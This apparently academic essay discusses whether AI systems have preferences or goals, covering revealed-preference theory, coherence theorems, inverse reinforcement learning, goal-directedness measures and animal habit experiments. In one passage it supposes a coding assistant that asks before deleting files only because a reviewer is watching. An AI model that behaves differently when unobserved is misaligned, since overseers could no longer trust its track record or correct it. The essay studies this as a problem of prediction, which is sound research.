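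Thoma (2021) gives a more cautious defence in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. She doesn't deny that people have desires. She points out that people sometimes choose from habit or impulse and sometimes after long thought, and that economists have successfully applied the theory of choice to rats and pigeons. A theory that doesn't specify the mental causes of choice can cover all these cases.

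Thoma's main argument concerns how finely a utility function must distinguish outcomes. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to keep her nerves down. If the only outcomes in the model are "coffee" and "tea", no consistent preference for either drink fits both days. Indifference doesn't fit either, because each day she would have looked for the drink she chose if her flatmate had misplaced it. To make her consistent, the model must include outcomes such as "tea, before an important meeting, when this isn't the last tea bag". Everyday psychology explains both choices with two broad desires, for the taste of coffee and for calm nerves. Thoma sees no reason to suppose that she also has a ranking of all the detailed outcomes, since weighing the broad desires may lead directly to a choice. She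 concludes that we should read the utility function as a record of choices, and use it to work out what the broad desires are.

The child with a juice shard and a friend shard is a similar case. No fixed ranking of juice and play fits her choices, but a ranking of more detailed outcomes, such as "juice when in the kitchen" and "play when in the garden", does. On the shard theorist's account, the shards cause her behaviour and the ranking only summarises it. So if one person says that a network's choices fit a utility function and another says that the network is a bundle of shards, both may be right. They disagree only if the first person thinks the function is also a part of the network.

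### The case for preferences as unobservables

Dietrich and List reply that scientists constantly use what they can observe to learn about what they can't. Nobody has seen an electron directly, but physicists don't regard electrons as shorthand for readings on their instruments. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived. In the same way, economists can treat choices as evidence of preferences without treating the two as the same thing. There is also no reason for choices to remain the only evidence. Better microscopes let scientists see what earlier generations could only speculate about, and economists could likewise learn about preferences from what people say or from their physiology.

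Psychologists and linguists have had this dispute before. Noam Chomsky argued in 1959 that treating children as systems of stimulus and response cannot explain how they learn language. Children hardly ever make certain mistakes that would be easy to make, given the ways words can combine. This is evidence of structure in the learner that isn't visible in the behaviour alone.

Mentalism of this kind doesn't reduce preferences to events in the brain. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't replace talk of preferences with neuroscience, but they think the right response is to distinguish minds from brains rather than ignore minds. Two calculators with different circuits can both add, and two people could both prefer coffee even if different patterns of neurons underlie the preference. A mentalist therefore needn't expect to find an AI system's desire in a single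 neuron.

Choices alone also can't determine what someone prefers, because choices depend on beliefs. In an example that Beck borrows from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he has mistaken it for avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi would make bad predictions about his next meal. Elliott (2021) describes a view, drawn from David Lewis, on which beliefs and desires are typically linked to what a person has perceived as well as to what they choose. If we knew that Sam had just read the word "avocado" on the jar, we would suspect a mistake.

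Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this. She allows beliefs into the description of the options, so that Sam chose what he took to be avocado, but she leaves out motives and still treats preferences as patterns of choice. Beck objects that Sam has many beliefs about the spoonful, including the colour of the spoon, so Thoma needs a way to pick out the relevant ones. Thoma's rule is to include a feature if believing that the option has it would change the choice. Beck argues that such a belief changes the choice only when one of the agent's motives is sensitive to that feature, so the rule still depends on motives. I think Thoma can reply that experimenters could discover which beliefs matter by varying them one at a time, without any theory of motives. But they could not explain why those beliefs mattered, so they would have to test each new feature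 separately.

Behaviourists face the related objection that if preferring coffee is nothing more than choosing it, the preference can't cause the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that a preference can explain a choice by showing how it fits with many other choices. The economist I. M. D. Little made a similar point in 1949 when he compared a consumer's preferences to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though surveyors draw it only from the terrain. But a map is reliable only for the ground the surveyors covered, and preferences inferred from choices have a similar weakness.

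### Dispositions and the norm of maximising

In *Preferences*, Guala (2019) rejects both readings and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many causal bases. Fragility can also have different causal bases. A wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, for different reasons, and they are fragile even while nobody is dropping them. A preference for coffee would be a disposition to choose coffee when one believes it is on offer, and it might rest on habit in one person and careful reflection in another. Guala thinks this explains why economists are reluctant to say what preferences are.

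His view suits trained networks well, since we often know what a network tends to do long before we know why. It also allows "it prefers X" to be true of two networks that would behave very differently after further training.

The choice of reading also affects what it means to tell someone to maximise expected utility. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that mentalism is the better reading for describing agents, but that we need behaviourism to say how they ought to choose. Suppose that 0.7 measures how strongly the woman in the earlier example desires the book, compared with the concert. It isn't clear why she should then be indifferent between the book and a 70% chance of the concert. She might dislike risk and want better odds, and it isn't obvious that this would be irrational. For a behaviourist, 0.7 is the probability at which she was indifferent,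 so it already reflects any dislike of risk, and the norm requires only that her preferences obey the axioms.

That makes the norm easier to defend but less useful. José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009) that if an agent's choices define its utilities, decision theory cannot restrict what the agent does in a novel situation. An agent facing a new kind of choice can't consult its utilities first, because its choice will help determine what they are. Engineers who program a planner to maximise expected utility need the mentalist version, because the planner must have utilities before it can choose.

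### Functions written in and functions fitted

A route planner might be programmed to minimise the minutes of driving plus twice the toll in pounds. If a toll road takes 40 minutes and costs £6, it scores 52. A free road that takes 55 minutes scores 55, so the planner picks the toll road. If the programmer raises the weight on tolls from two to five, the toll road scores 70 and the planner picks the free road. The planner's utility function (the score with the sign reversed) is an inner state by construction. We can find it and change the planner's behaviour by editing it.

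Suppose a network is trained to copy the routes that taxi drivers take. We could record 10,000 of its choices, fit the same formula, and find that a weight of two accounts for nearly all of them. Changing the two to a five in our formula would do nothing to the network. It might contain something that trades minutes against pounds, or it might only have learned which roads drivers tend to use. If the toll on one road tripled overnight and the network received the new price, it would start to avoid that road if it traded minutes against pounds, but if it had only learned drivers' habits, it would carry on as before until someone retrained it.

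Researchers sometimes ask a language model thousands of questions about which of two outcomes it prefers and fit utilities to the answers, or try to infer a reward function from an agent's behavior. In either case, a good fit shows that the function describes the choices well. It is evidence about the mechanism inside the system only if rival mechanisms would have produced a worse fit.

Some AI systems combine the two cases. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, discusses agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a text file with its backstory, its goals and a running record of what it observes. A program passes the important parts to a language model, which writes a plan for the day. One agent, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked them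 what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

Belrose and Pope doubted that training would give a network a goal slot, but Smallville's designers built one from ordinary software. If someone replaced the party with a chess tournament in the file, the same language model would presumably start planning the tournament. So the goal is an inner state of the whole agent, much as the toll weight is an inner state of the route planner, but this doesn't show that the language model itself wants a party.

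### Ascribing desires to language models

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test the Smallville agents against several theories of desire. For dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner meets this condition. It also qualifies under interpretationism, because little besides the party connects its many conversations that day. Representationalists, who apply Fodor's conditions for inner states, can point to the sentence in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the agents may have no desires if desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, or if desire is defined by its place in human psychology.

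The behavioural tests are fairly easy to pass. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. Dennett credits a system with desires only if talk of beliefs and desires explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This rules out thermometers, but "better" leaves a lot of room for disagreement about networks, where the physical explanation involves billions of numbers.

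Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models without assuming that the models store a list of goals. They start with the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and adds no meanings of its own. This view can explain much new text, whose meaning might derive from the human writing behind it. It less easily explains how a model can introduce a new name for a new thing, because no earlier writer used the name that way. If the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, it could give the name its meaning as a person would. An interpretationist can say the model has them if attributing them explains its behaviour simply and fits what it would have done in other circumstances.

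Goldstein and Lederman's view goes beyond revealed preference. Their criterion is whether a system is predictable as a rational agent, and they ascribe beliefs and desires together, which gives them a way to handle cases like Sam's wasabi. They can also regard the desires as real. But they agree with behaviourists that two systems that behave the same way in all possible circumstances must have the same desires, whatever their internal differences.

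Goldstein and Levinstein also require inner representations that carry information about the world, cause the model's outputs and take part in sensible reasoning, among other conditions. Their doubts about language models concern action. Agents built on language models can now finish long programming jobs by dividing them into parts, running tests and revising the plan when something fails. To an interpretationist, this looks like a desire to meet the user's specification. But the goal comes from the user's prompt, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. Goldstein and Levinstein also raise Raphaël Millière's worry that training, system prompts and users each contribute competing dispositions, so an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork.

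They regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as using different means to a single end. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own desires, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. This keeps desires but makes them short-lived. The other is that a stable desire, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied answers. That could be true, but someone who proposes it needs to say in advance what would please a given user, because otherwise any answer will seem to confirm it.

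Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have the easier task in the end. We have far less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but we can inspect everything inside them. Economists who restricted themselves to choices could justify doing so because they couldn't observe what happened inside their subjects' heads. That justification isn't available to anyone who has a network's weights.

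### Is behaviourism eliminativism under another name?

Some behaviourists were open eliminativists. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield predicted that his colleagues would discard words such as "mind" and "ideas", and said it still had to be shown that a speaker has no ideas and that "the noise is sufficient". Gul and Pesendorfer instead keep the word "preference" and define it in terms of choices. A behaviourist of this kind thinks "the network prefers the toll road" is true whenever the network reliably takes the toll road, while an eliminativist thinks it is false, or at least that we should stop saying it.

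They disagree more about a word than about what is inside the network. Neither expects to find a preference there or would cite one as the cause of what the network does. Thoma, by contrast, treats the detailed utility function as a summary but keeps broad desires, such as the desire for calm nerves, as real causes of choice. This is in effect a partial eliminativism, close to what a shard theorist would say about a network.

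Keeping the word "want" for AI systems is useful in practice. If a system reliably takes whatever steps will lead to some result, people nearby need to know that, whether or not anything inside it deserves to be called a desire. Nate Soares, who has long warned about advanced AI, uses "wanting" in a similar behavioural sense. But a behaviourist who says that a network prefers something has to specify whether this covers only the choices it has made or also those it would make. The narrower claim is safe but predicts nothing, while the broader one needs justification because it goes beyond the evidence.

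### What each reading predicts when the situation changes

In Beck's version of Thoma's morning drinks example, we observe Thoma only on days without meetings. She always takes coffee, so we fit a utility function that ranks coffee above tea. The function summarises her observed choices perfectly, but it is wrong about the mechanism that produces them, even before we see her choose tea, because it rules out a mechanism that responds to meetings. Beck counts this in favour of mentalism, because a mentalist who proposes a utility function makes a claim about the mechanism and so can be wrong in a way that matters for the next prediction.

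In an AI version of this example, a coding assistant has had 1,000 opportunities to delete a user's files without asking, and has asked every time. Each time, a human reviewer was reading its log, and the log showed that the reviewer was reading it. We want to know what the assistant will do when there is no reviewer.

If the fitted function only summarizes past choices, it implies nothing about the new case. An economist would normally extend it and predict that the assistant will ask, which assumes that the reviewer made no difference. A mentalist would want to know which state produced the 1,000 requests. If it was a desire to protect the user's files, the requests should continue, but if it was a desire to avoid the reviewer's objections, they may stop. Both explanations fit the record equally well, but one could try to tell them apart by looking for a representation of the reviewer in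 the assistant's activations, changing it, and seeing whether the requests stop.

A behaviourist can answer that we should run the assistant without a reviewer and add the result to the data. This is a good test and often the easiest one, but it works only if the assistant believes that nobody is reading, so the experimenter has to find out about its beliefs as well as its choices. It also covers only the features that someone thought to vary, and the 1,000 cases may have been alike in many other ways.

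On Guala's view, the assistant has a disposition to ask, and how long it lasts depends on its causal basis. Further training might replace one basis with another without changing any of the answers on the original 1,000 tests. Someone who repeated those tests would then have no warning that the assistant's behaviour without a reviewer had changed.

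## What theorems say about reading goals off behaviour

Nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet, so it would help to know something about its goals in advance. Many people who work on AI safety have thought a mathematical argument provides such knowledge. They expect a sufficiently capable system to act as if it maximises expected utility, because someone could exploit any other pattern of choices. Whether this tells us anything about the system's goals depends on what the utility function is allowed to be about.

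### Going round in circles

Suppose an agent prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice, and tea to coffee, and will pay a penny to swap its drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, a trader can swap the tea for juice, the juice for coffee, and the coffee for tea, charging a penny each time. The agent ends up with tea again, three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function over drinks fits these preferences, because it would have to assign juice a higher number than tea, coffee a higher number than juice, and tea a higher number than coffee.

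According to coherence arguments, a capable agent would notice that it was losing by its own standards and change its behaviour, so we should expect its preferences to be consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. Some people go further and infer that the agent will pursue some goal in the world by whatever means work.

Rohin Shah attacked that further inference in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any agent at all, and let h be the whole history of what has happened so far. Then define

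U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent's actual behaviour scores the maximum at every step, so the agent maximises this function. The drinker above scores 1 for each swap it accepts, 99 in all, and would have scored less by keeping its money, so by this function's standard nobody has exploited it.

Shah's other examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise a utility function of this kind, and nobody can pump money out of either, but neither seems to want anything. So if all we know about a system is that some utility function fits its behaviour, we can't tell whether it has goals. Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but he argues that this is a fact about the people who build agents and doesn't follow from any theorem about consistent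 choice. He also expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals, because people can only write down fairly simple functions.

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), objects to an earlier step. People in AI safety often refer to theorems showing that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available to it. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. The results people cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, derive a utility function from axioms about preferences and don't mention exploitation. Defending the axioms requires separate money-pump arguments, and he thinks the one for completeness fails.

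A household robot might have no preference between mending the roof and painting the fence, yet not be indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, a small bonus would settle the matter. But when its owner offers £5 for painting the fence, the robot still has no preference between that and mending the roof, although it prefers painting the fence with the £5 to painting it without. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the roof would need the same number as both the fence alone and the fence with £5, and those two must have different numbers. Thornley points out that an agent like this can protect itself from exploitation by never taking an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. If a trader persuades the robot to swap the fence with £5 for the roof, the robot will then refuse to swap the roof for the fence alone, because it has already given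 up the fence with £5.

The ranking the robot acts on depends on which swaps it has already made. After the first swap, it acts as if it ranked the roof at least as high as the fence with £5, so one could say that the rule fills in its missing preferences. But if it had started with the roof and swapped it for the fence alone, it would have acted on a different ranking, so no single utility function was behind its choices all along. An agent can therefore have several goals, no fixed rate of exchange between them, and no weakness that a trader could exploit. A bundle of shards might be such an agent.

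### Utilities over simple outcomes

Shah's construction works only because it treats whole histories as outcomes, including the agent's latest action. If outcomes are simple things like drinks and money, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility rules out many behaviours, including the drinker's circular trading. Defenders of coherence arguments add that training usually rewards results. A system rewarded for finishing the day with a drink and plenty of money would soon stop trading in circles, even though doing so maximises some utility function over histories.

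This is a good reply, but it relies on a premise about what training rewards, and that premise needs evidence about training. Restricting outcomes to snapshots of the world also leaves out things we care about, such as whether an assistant asks before deleting files, since the computer may end up in the same state either way.

It can be hard to judge from outside which outcomes an agent cares about. A return trip to Paris looks like a money pump to someone who records only where the traveller is and how much money she has. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses this example, but argues against Shah that coherence arguments do imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. If an agent already cares somewhat about outcomes and finds that its inconsistencies waste what it cares about, it has a reason to remove them. The strength of this pressure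 depends on how much the agent already cares about outcomes, so the twitching robot would be under none.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but suggests that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. One plausible connection is description length. "It goes to the cheese" is much shorter than a list of what a mouse does in each of 10,000 positions, whereas Shah's function for the twitching robot just restates the robot's policy. Perhaps we should credit a system with a goal when the goal describes its behaviour much more briefly than a list of its actions would. This seems sensible, but simplicity is a poor guide to which goal to ascribe.

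### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) introduced the problem of working backwards from an agent's policy to the rewards it is maximising. In this literature, a "reward function" is whatever the agent itself is trying to maximise, so it is closer to a utility function than to the training signal in Turner's rubbish-robot example.

A policy π is the best one for a reward function exactly when the agent could never gain by doing something else once and then going back to π. In symbols,

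Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every situation s and every action a

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows π afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Each inequality excludes some reward functions, but typically a whole region of them remains. The region always includes the function that gives zero everywhere, because then every inequality reads 0 ≥ 0.

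Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the scale and zero point of rewards are arbitrary, as they are for utilities.

Other ambiguities change what we would say the agent wants. Suppose a robot in a porch can walk through the hall to the kitchen, where it gets 10 points, or step into the garden, where it gets 6. It goes to the kitchen. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that the same policies remain best if we assign every place a number, called its potential, and add to the reward for each move the potential of the place entered minus that of the place left. (If later rewards are discounted, the potential of the place entered must be too.) Suppose the hall has a potential of 8 and every other place 0. Entering the hall now earns 8 points and going on to the kitchen earns 10 −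 8 = 2. Most of the reward on this route now comes from entering the hall, but the total is still 10, and the garden is still worth 6. If someone built a door from the hall to the garden, that route would earn 8 and then 6 − 8 = −2, which also totals 6.

So we could say that the robot wants to reach the kitchen, or that it mostly likes being in the hall. Both descriptions predict the same choices however we rearrange the house. We can tell them apart only by changing the robot's rewards directly. If we deleted the reward for arriving in the kitchen, a robot with the original rewards would go to the garden instead, but a robot with the altered ones would still go for the 8 points in the hall.

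### Three mice that behave alike

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption, because people make systematic mistakes. They describe an agent as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. All the agent's skill and all its biases belong to the planner. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π. If a mouse always moves towards cheese, at least three pairs fit:

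- The mouse gets reward for moving towards cheese, and its planner picks the action with the most reward.
- The mouse gets a penalty for moving towards cheese, and its planner picks the action with the least reward.
- The mouse gets zero reward for everything, and its planner produces "move towards cheese" whatever the reward function is.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any policy if we choose a suitable planner. Watching the agent for longer won't help, because they assume that the observer already knows what it would do in every situation. They compare their result to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption.

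Preferring simpler descriptions doesn't rule out the perverse mouse, which hates cheese and always does what it likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the perverse mouse is almost as simple as the sensible one. The mouse with no reward is simpler still. Any compatible planner and reward function together produce the policy, so describing them can't take much less than the shortest description of the policy itself. Adding "and the reward is zero" to that description barely lengthens it.

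For people, the pair we would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to include our biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include why this happens and how large the effect is.

The mouse with zero reward is a formal version of eliminativism, since it has a policy but no desires. It fits the evidence as well as any other mouse, so even a complete record of behaviour can never refute eliminativism by itself.

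This gives eliminativists less support than it might seem to. The shortest program for the mouse's policy might well represent where the cheese is and plan a route to it. Calling that program a planner with zero reward moves the desire into the planner but doesn't remove it. The three mice would also respond differently to changes inside them. If we replaced each one's reward function with a reward for moving towards peppermint, the sensible mouse would go to the peppermint, the perverse one would avoid it, and the third would carry on towards the cheese. We can't do this to a real mouse, but we can try something similar with a network.

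People tend to agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which desires are likely and which plans are sensible. These assumptions may work partly because other people are so like us. A trained network is much less like us, so the same assumptions could mislead us about it even if they make its behaviour seem easy to understand.

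### Changing the environment

Some of the ambiguity goes away if the experimenter can choose the environments. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can freely choose where each action leads, a small number of environments is enough to recover the reward function, up to its scale and zero point.

We can use lotteries to measure how much a mouse values a place. We offer it a choice between going there and entering a chute that leads to its favourite place with probability p and otherwise to its least favourite. We start with p at one half, then raise it if the mouse chooses the place and lower it if the mouse chooses the chute. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Amin and Singh show that when only certain mazes are available, always picking the one expected to reveal the most comes close to the best possible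 strategy.

Amin and Singh's result requires an agent that always acts optimally, so it can't rule out the perverse mouse. It also assumes that rewards attach to places and not to moves, which excludes the robot's altered rewards for entering and leaving the hall. Observing the agent in any number of environments can't rule out zero reward either, because an agent that doesn't care what happens may do exactly what an agent with preferences would do. Amin and Singh handle this by requiring their method to succeed only when the true reward isn't constant. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it assumes that the agent has preferences, which is what realists and eliminativists disagree about.

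Developers usually have less freedom than this, and observe a system in some environments before using it in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much developers can predict from those observations. They generously assume that the system acts as if it maximises expected utility using a model of the world, that the observer knows its utility function, and that the system's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it trained.

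In the main example that Bellot and colleagues give, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects recovery. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 0 helps 40% of patients and treatment 1 helps 60%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. Now it has to treat people who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues build two models of the disease that agree completely on what happens in training. In one, treatment 0 would help 20% of the new patients and treatment 1 would help 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. We know the AI's goal and what it did before, but we can't tell which treatment it will choose because we don't know which model it has learned.

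They also derive an exact condition for when observers can rule a choice out. In this example, we could be sure that the AI won't choose treatment 0 for the new patients if

P₁(good blood pressure and recovery) + P₀(good blood pressure and no recovery) > 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the proportions in training under each treatment. Here they are 0.4 and 0.2, which falls well short. Neither proportion can be larger than the share of patients with good blood pressure, so the condition can hold only if more than half the patients in training already had it. The coding assistant that always asked before deleting files had never worked without a reviewer, so on this approach its record rules out nothing about what it will do unobserved.

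Observing a system in several environments narrows the range of possibilities, and so does knowing something about what causes what. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that conditions have changed in some unspecified way, its past behaviour rules out no choice. Behaviour also can't establish whether the system believes its decisions are fair, under a common definition by which a decision is fair if the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

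We can infer less from behaviour if the system has learned a proxy for the intended goal. Suppose that whenever a test shows a patient is healthy, there is at least a 90% chance that the AI's own measure of health agrees. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 by the AI's measure could then be as low as −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.4 when we knew its utility function exactly. If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to the test, the bound falls to −1, and we can infer nothing from behaviour. These results make a strong case against predicting future behaviour from past behaviour alone, because they hold even for an observer who knows far more than anyone does about a real network.

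### Scoring goal-directedness

It might be easier to measure how strongly a system's behaviour suggests a given goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares how well two hypotheses predict a system's choices: that it pursues a certain utility function with some degree of competence, and that it chooses at random.

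For a single choice among n actions, the hypothesis that a system is pursuing utility function U gives action a in situation s the probability

p(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a | s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′ | s))

Here the sum runs over all the available actions, and β is the system's competence. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The formula assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how much utility it manages to get, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. The score is then

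MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log p(a | s) − log(1/n)

with the average taken over what the system actually does. When there are several choices, one adds up their contributions.

In the simplest case, cheese lies to a mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best β is log 2, because the formula then predicts the same 80%. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random choice would give log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that finds it half the time scores 0.

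A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues consider this desirable, since a mouse is unlikely to avoid cheese that reliably by accident, but they note that the score could easily be made negative for such mice. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse mouse, which seeks cheese but hates it, this mouse avoids cheese.

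MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, though the agent still acted perfectly, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they let the method search for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted those in particular. The score therefore measures evidence of a goal rather than the strength of a desire.

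Shah's problem returns if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions. Any system that behaves predictably then gets the top score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring effects on something else, such as the mouse's position, and they warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. The researcher chooses what to measure, and if the system pursues something that nobody thought of, the score will be misleadingly low. The score also depends on the situations the system is in. Two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if they make different first moves and end up in different places.

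### Which cheese, and can the mouse reach it?

Rajcic and Søgaard think problems like these are more fundamental. Besides their mouse in a maze without cheese, they imagine a mouse whose paths all lead into the same black hole, and a stone that craves cheese but can't move. In each case, the score can't separate having a goal from being able to affect whether it is achieved. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't influence, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this may resolve the stone example.

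If the score measures evidence, a zero for the stone is correct, because nothing the stone does could be evidence of whether it craves cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method, proposed by Everitt and colleagues in 2025, that first measures a system's abilities and then how fully it uses them on a task. This helps with goals that someone has thought to test.

Their objection about which goal the score measures is harder to answer. They ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese would chase a replacement, whether it would go if it could eat the cheese only later, and whether it would accept cream cheese. Experiments can settle some of these questions. If we put a fresh piece on one side and the old piece on the other, and vary the sides, a mouse that wants the old piece will follow it. But we can always add another condition to the description of a goal, so no finite series of tests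 will cover them all.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high on their measure of goal-directedness for the earlier outcome as for the later one. Suppose a mouse can reach the cheese only through a particular tunnel. It will score at least as high for reaching the end of the tunnel as for getting the cheese. The score therefore doesn't distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means.

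Goals are harder to infer from behaviour when several agents interact. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An observer who wants to score either mouse has the same difficulty, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Game theory offers ways to calculate this, but they require assumptions about what each mouse knows, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Since AI agents increasingly deal with people and with each other, this limits what anyone can measure in practice, though it doesn't suggest that the mice have no goals.

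Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that goal-directedness isn't an objective measure is partly right. A system's score depends on the utility function, variables and environment that the researcher chooses. But once those are fixed, two people who calculate the score correctly will agree. A train's speed also depends on what it is measured against, and we don't usually think of speed as subjective. The comparison favours Rajcic and Søgaard in one respect, because physicists have a rule for converting a speed relative to the platform into a speed relative to another train, whereas nobody has a general rule for converting a score for getting cheese into a score for ending hunger.

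A realist can accept all this and treat the scores as imperfect evidence of an inner state, as a doctor treats a patient's answers about pain. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the scores as one tool among several, but they would prefer to put AI agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without trying to decide what the agents want. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that no score would detect. But someone still has to use the simulation to predict what the agents will do outside it, and Bellot and colleagues' limits apply to that prediction whether or not it mentions goals.

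## Evidence from animals and people

People first applied the word "desire" to themselves and other animals, and shard theory relies on an account of how children come to value things. If rats and children had no inner goal states, we would have little reason to expect such states in neural networks. Besides observing an animal's choices, psychologists can change how much it wants an outcome, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

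### Pressing for spoiled food

A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. It may press because it wants pellets and has learned that pressing produces them. Or the reward may only have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. The rat will press in either case while it is hungry and the pellets are good.

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), distinguished habit from goal-directed action using what is now called the outcome-devaluation test. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made the rats ill with lithium chloride when they ate the pellets, until they ate fewer. Then they let the rats press again without delivering any pellets. A rat that presses from habit should carry on as before, while one that presses to get pellets should slow down. The pellets must be withheld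 because a rat that got one could learn from the unpleasant result, which would weaken even a pure habit.

De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that rats press less for the spoiled food after moderate training, but keep pressing after extensive training. The moderately trained rats therefore seem to have desires in the sense used here. Something in them combines with what they know about the lever to produce pressing, and stops doing so when pellets lose their appeal. With more repetition, this goal-directed action turns into something like a reflex, whereas in shard theory's juice story a reflex develops into a desire. Both changes could happen in the same animal, but more training doesn't always make behaviour more goal-directed.

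Whether behavior becomes habitual depends on more than the amount of training. De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats that could choose between two responses during training stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. Habits also form more easily when a lever gives a reward only for the first press after some time has passed, so that pressing faster earns little extra, than when it gives one after a certain number of presses. Some rats stay goal-directed even after long training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals that had just drunk alcohol still pressed less for it after at least 100 training sessions. Over time, some individuals became less sensitive to having just drunk alcohol, and others became more sensitive.

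### The same test in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people behave like the rats. In their small study, 31 volunteers spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they were tired of it. The three-day group was more likely to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times to produce habits through extra training. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock equipment and told the students so. Students who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to make pointless presses than those who had practised twice.

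Two of the other experiments repeated Tricomi's method. In one, the one-day group pressed about 2,100 times on average during training and the three-day group about 11,400 times. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had eaten their fill of. Their pressing for it fell, relative to their pressing for the snack they still wanted, by 1.41 presses a second in the one-day group and 1.39 in the three-day group.

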